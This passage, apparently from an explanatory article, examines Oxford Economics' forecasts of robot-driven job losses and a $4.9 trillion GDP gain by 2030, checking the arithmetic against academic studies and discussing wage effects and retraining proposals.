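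Palesch's analysis used a different method from the 2019 estimate, in which the firm expected American manufacturing to lose 1.7 million jobs, so it doesn't update that figure. The 2019 estimate started from the number of robots and used past data to work out how many jobs each one displaced. Palesch asked which jobs machines could do, in all sectors and with other kinds of automation included. An employer may never automate a job that a machine could do, and Palesch says that vulnerability doesn't mean "an imminent jobs collapse". Acemoglu and Restrepo had also objected that earlier studies of this type ignore how other industries and occupations respond.

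The new study strengthens one of the 2019 report's warnings. Oxford Economics had traced the careers of more than 35,000 American workers and found that over half of those who left production jobs went into transport, construction and maintenance, or office work, all of which it considered highly vulnerable to automation. Palesch now ranks transport and logistics as the most vulnerable sector, estimating that about 60% of its jobs could be automated within 20 years.

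## The estimated $4.9 trillion gain from faster adoption

Oxford Economics calculated its forecast of a 5.3%, or $4.9 trillion, gain in GDP in 2030 by first estimating productivity and then running a simulation in its Global Economic Model.

### How the calculation works

The calculation starts from an estimate that 1% more robots per manufacturing worker raises output per worker by 0.1%. Logistics Manager quotes the firm as saying this gain is "across the wider workforce", so it includes workers in offices, shops and hospitals. If a country has 100,000 robots and its number of factory workers stays the same, adding 1,000 robots would raise average output per worker across the economy by 0.1%.

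The model's second step estimates the effects of higher productivity. In a model of this kind, goods become cheaper to make, so companies cut prices or keep larger profits. Households can then buy more with their incomes, and companies invest in new buildings and machines to meet the extra demand, which raises output again. Trade spreads some of the gain to other countries. Vision Systems Design lists lower prices, higher real incomes and larger tax revenues among the benefits Oxford Economics expected.

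Oxford Economics disclosed little about the simulation. The long excerpt in Asian Robotics Review gives the change in installations, the resulting gain in 2030, and a general statement that faster adoption helps growth in the short and medium term. It doesn't include which countries would get the extra robots, what the robots would cost, or how quickly displaced workers would find other jobs.

### What the $4.9 trillion measures

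The $4.9 trillion is only the extra gain from adopting robots faster than in the baseline, so the matching job loss is the number of *additional* jobs that faster adoption would displace, not the 20 million. The firm's press release, which Prolific London ran almost word for word, doesn't include that number. RealClearPolicy mentioned a "high-investment scenario" with up to 30 million lost jobs, which may be the same scenario, but that is a guess.

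If each robot displaces 1.6 manufacturing jobs, as Oxford Economics estimates, and the baseline leads to 14 million robots, the faster scenario would displace roughly 4.5–6.7 million more manufacturing jobs than the baseline (own calculation). The lower figure applies if installations rise above the baseline gradually, and the higher one if they are 30% above it from 2019 onwards.

In Oxford Economics' scenario, annual robot installations would have to reach about 2.9 million in 2030 if the baseline leads to 14 million robots, or 4.9 million if it leads to 20 million (own calculations). The IFR's forecasts imply about 864,000. BBC News' *Robots 'to replace up to 20 million factory jobs' by 2030* (2019) described a much weaker condition for the gain, "a 30% rise in robot installations worldwide". Factories installed about 422,000 robots in 2018 and first exceeded that by 30%, or about 549,000,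 in 2022.

### Checking the sums

Under the 0.1% estimate, having 30% more robots per manufacturing worker in 2030 than in the baseline would raise output per worker by about 3%. But 30% more installations produce 30% more robots only if the higher rate applies from the start. The firm wrote of reaching that rate "by 2030", which suggests a gradual rise. If the gap in installations widened evenly from zero in 2018 to 30% in 2030, the stock of robots would be about 20% larger and output per worker about 2% higher (own calculations). Displacing factory workers would also raise the number of robots per remaining worker, but that adds only 0.2–0.3 percentage points to the gain.

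So 2–3 percentage points of the 5.3% must come from the model's other effects or from an assumption that the firm didn't publish. Extra investment is the most likely source. In a textbook growth model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, a 3% gain in efficiency would eventually raise output by 4.5%, because companies respond by adding capital. That is still less than 5.3%, and the full effect would take many years.

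The 2019 simulation may also have counted some of this investment twice. Output per worker already reflects the machines people work with, so the 0.1% estimate may include some of the investment. If the firm entered the estimate in the model as a pure gain in efficiency, the model would add the investment again. Oxford Economics' *Don't fear the robots—but do prepare for them* (2021) reports a later simulation that took a similar approach, using robots' effect on *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. It is unclear whether the 2019 simulation worked the same way.

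The $4.9 trillion figure looks too low to be 5.3% of world GDP in 2030. It implies a world economy of about $92 trillion, in 2019 prices. The world economy was already worth about $87 trillion in 2019, and forecasters at the time expected it to grow by a little under 3% a year. At 2.7% a year, it would reach about $117 trillion in 2030, and 5.3% of that is $6.2 trillion. Oxford Economics may have applied its percentage to an economy close to the size of 2019's, or its total may leave out some countries. Applying the 0.1% estimate directly to a $117 trillion economy gives a gain of $2.3–3.5 trillion (own calculations).

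### Is the 0.1% estimate plausible?

If 1% more robots raised world GDP by 0.1%, each additional robot in 2019 would have had to add almost $4 million a year to world output (own calculation). That year, 1% more robots meant about 22,500 machines, and 0.1% of world GDP was about $87 billion. Supply Chain Dive reports 2018 sales of $16.5 billion for 422,000 robots, an average price of about $39,000. Installation and surrounding equipment cost extra, but it is hard to see how a machine that replaces 1.6 workers could add $4 million a year to output.

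The estimate probably includes more than the effect of robots. Countries that buy robots also tend to modernize their factories in other ways, and a statistical comparison can easily include the gains from those changes in the estimated effect of robots. If so, installing 30% more robots wouldn't produce the full gain unless countries made the other improvements too.

The best-known independent study found a productivity effect of similar size. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1993 and 2007. They compared 14 industries across 17 developed countries (*Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, Robohub, 2015). To keep booming industries from distorting the result, they predicted each industry's robot use from how well its tasks suited robots. They also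 found higher total factor productivity and lower prices.

Oxford Economics' estimate implies that the tripling of the world's robot stock over two decades would have added about 0.55 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker (own calculation). That is higher than Graetz and Michaels' figure, but the two cover different countries and periods. The larger problem is that growth from 2.25 million robots to 14 million over the forecast period would raise output per worker by about 20% in 12 years, or 1.5% a year, even before any faster adoption (own calculation), which is hard to believe for robots alone.

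Kromann, Malchow-Møller and colleagues also found a positive effect in *Automation and Productivity* (2019), using industry data from nine countries. An increase of one standard deviation in robot intensity, a typical difference in how heavily industries use robots, was associated with more than 6% higher total factor productivity.

A later reanalysis casts doubt on how much of this was due to robots. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner's *Robots at Work?* (2021; published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024) showed that Graetz and Michaels' results depend heavily on which industries the sample includes. Comparing car plants with industries that hardly use robots is risky because the two differ in many other ways that affect productivity. According to an abstract, the effects collapse when the comparison covers only industries that adopted many robots. Accounting for the make-up of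 the workforce restores the productivity effect but not the wage gains. Bekhtiar and colleagues found no effects at all for 2008–2015.

Robots probably do raise productivity, since companies would have little reason to buy them otherwise. But the evidence for an effect as large as 0.1% across a whole economy is weak, and the lack of any measurable effect after 2008 casts some doubt on a forecast that starts in 2019.

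### Do robots create as many jobs as they destroy?

The report claims only that robots create and destroy jobs at comparable rates. BBC News made the stronger claim that "as many jobs are created as lost". By 2021, Oxford Economics itself had written that robots ultimately create more jobs than they destroy.

The firm expected robots to create jobs directly, as well as through cheaper goods. Lambert mentioned design, installation and maintenance in a BBC Radio interview quoted by AIwire. In its press release, the firm promised "millions of new jobs" but gave no specific forecast to compare with the 20 million it expected to be lost. Vision Systems Design thought the new jobs were unlikely to match that number.

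The model's prediction of new jobs may also follow partly from its assumptions. Many large economic models assume that wages and interest rates adjust until unemployment returns to its normal level. In such a model, new jobs eventually replace the lost ones, whatever caused the losses. If Oxford Economics' model works this way, its results aren't independent evidence that the jobs will appear.

The outside evidence is mixed. Neither Graetz and Michaels nor Dauth and colleagues found an overall loss of jobs. But in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Full replacement of lost jobs is therefore possible but not automatic.

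Even where the totals balance, the gains and losses fall on different people. Oxford Economics, quoted in Supply Chain Dive, explained that factory goods are cheap to transport, so the households that benefit from lower prices are "widely dispersed", while the communities that depend on factory jobs are concentrated. Dent-Spargo reports that poorer regions would also find it harder to attract the new jobs. In *How can we stop robots making the economic divide even greater?*, Moore (2019) expected the owners of capital to gain most.

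Displaced workers may also end up in worse jobs. In *The pandemic is accelerating the rise of the robots*, written for Oxford Economics, Tinsley (2021) said that they should eventually find work, but that some might be "left working below their potential". Those workers would count as employed, so their loss would not appear in a comparison of jobs created and destroyed.

### The 2021 scenario in which wages fall

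In August 2021, Oxford Economics modelled a scenario in which robots spread through services and other sectors as they had through manufacturing. This would require robots to handle the cognitive tasks in work such as retail, customer service and healthcare. The firm ran the assumed effects on employment, wages and total factor productivity through its Global Economic Model.

In this scenario, the economy produces more, but real wages fall because employers can replace workers more easily. More of the gain goes to the owners of capital, and workers' share of national income shrinks. The fall in wages is partly an assumption, since the firm put effects on wages into the model. GDP counts profits as well as pay, so the forecast $4.9 trillion gain is compatible with lower wages.

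Oxford Economics considered this outcome unlikely because technology has historically created more jobs than it destroyed, but said it couldn't rule the outcome out because technological progress was getting faster. The historical record is a weak reason for confidence here, because in this scenario machines can do the kinds of work displaced people used to move into.

The firm's later work makes the scenario more plausible than it seemed in 2021. Lambert wrote in 2024 that supposedly safe jobs in finance, journalism and healthcare diagnostics were no longer safe. According to CBS News, Palesch says in the firm's recent study of American occupations that self-driving vehicles and warehouse automation have moved from research to "the scaling-up phase". The technical obstacle to robots in services is shrinking, though neither statement shows that wages will fall.

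### Proposals for sharing the gain

Oxford Economics advised governments not to obstruct robots, and to share the gains more evenly by helping vulnerable workers prepare. Moore argued that a country that held robots back would still lose factory jobs to more competitive countries, and would have none of the gains to spend on the people affected.

Urquhart (2019), in *Industrial robots may displace 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030*, lists the firm's proposals for each group:

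- **Governments** should identify the most vulnerable areas and invest there in infrastructure, training and welfare. They should also support places such as science parks where people can develop new skills.
- **Businesses** should tell workers openly about their plans for robots and pay for training.
- **Educators** should teach soft skills as well as technical ones, and design courses for displaced workers with local employers.
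- **Technology companies** should help with retraining and join industry-wide schemes to invest in people, such as profit sharing.
- **Workers** should work out which parts of their jobs are easy to automate, and expect to retrain throughout their careers.

Taylor, in *Robotization will add $5T to the world economy by 2030*, adds that governments could offer companies and workers financial incentives to take part in local retraining. Dent-Spargo reports that the firm also wanted governments to consider universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. Moore mentions using the tax system.

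Most of these proposals depend on retraining, which works best when robots displace people in a few occupations and other employers still need workers. Retraining would help much less in the 2021 scenario, where wages fall because machines can replace people in most sectors. Taxes, profit sharing and basic income could still move money from robot owners to everyone else, but the amounts would be modest. The whole $4.9 trillion, divided equally among the roughly 8.5 billion people expected in 2030, would be about $580 each for the year (own calculation).
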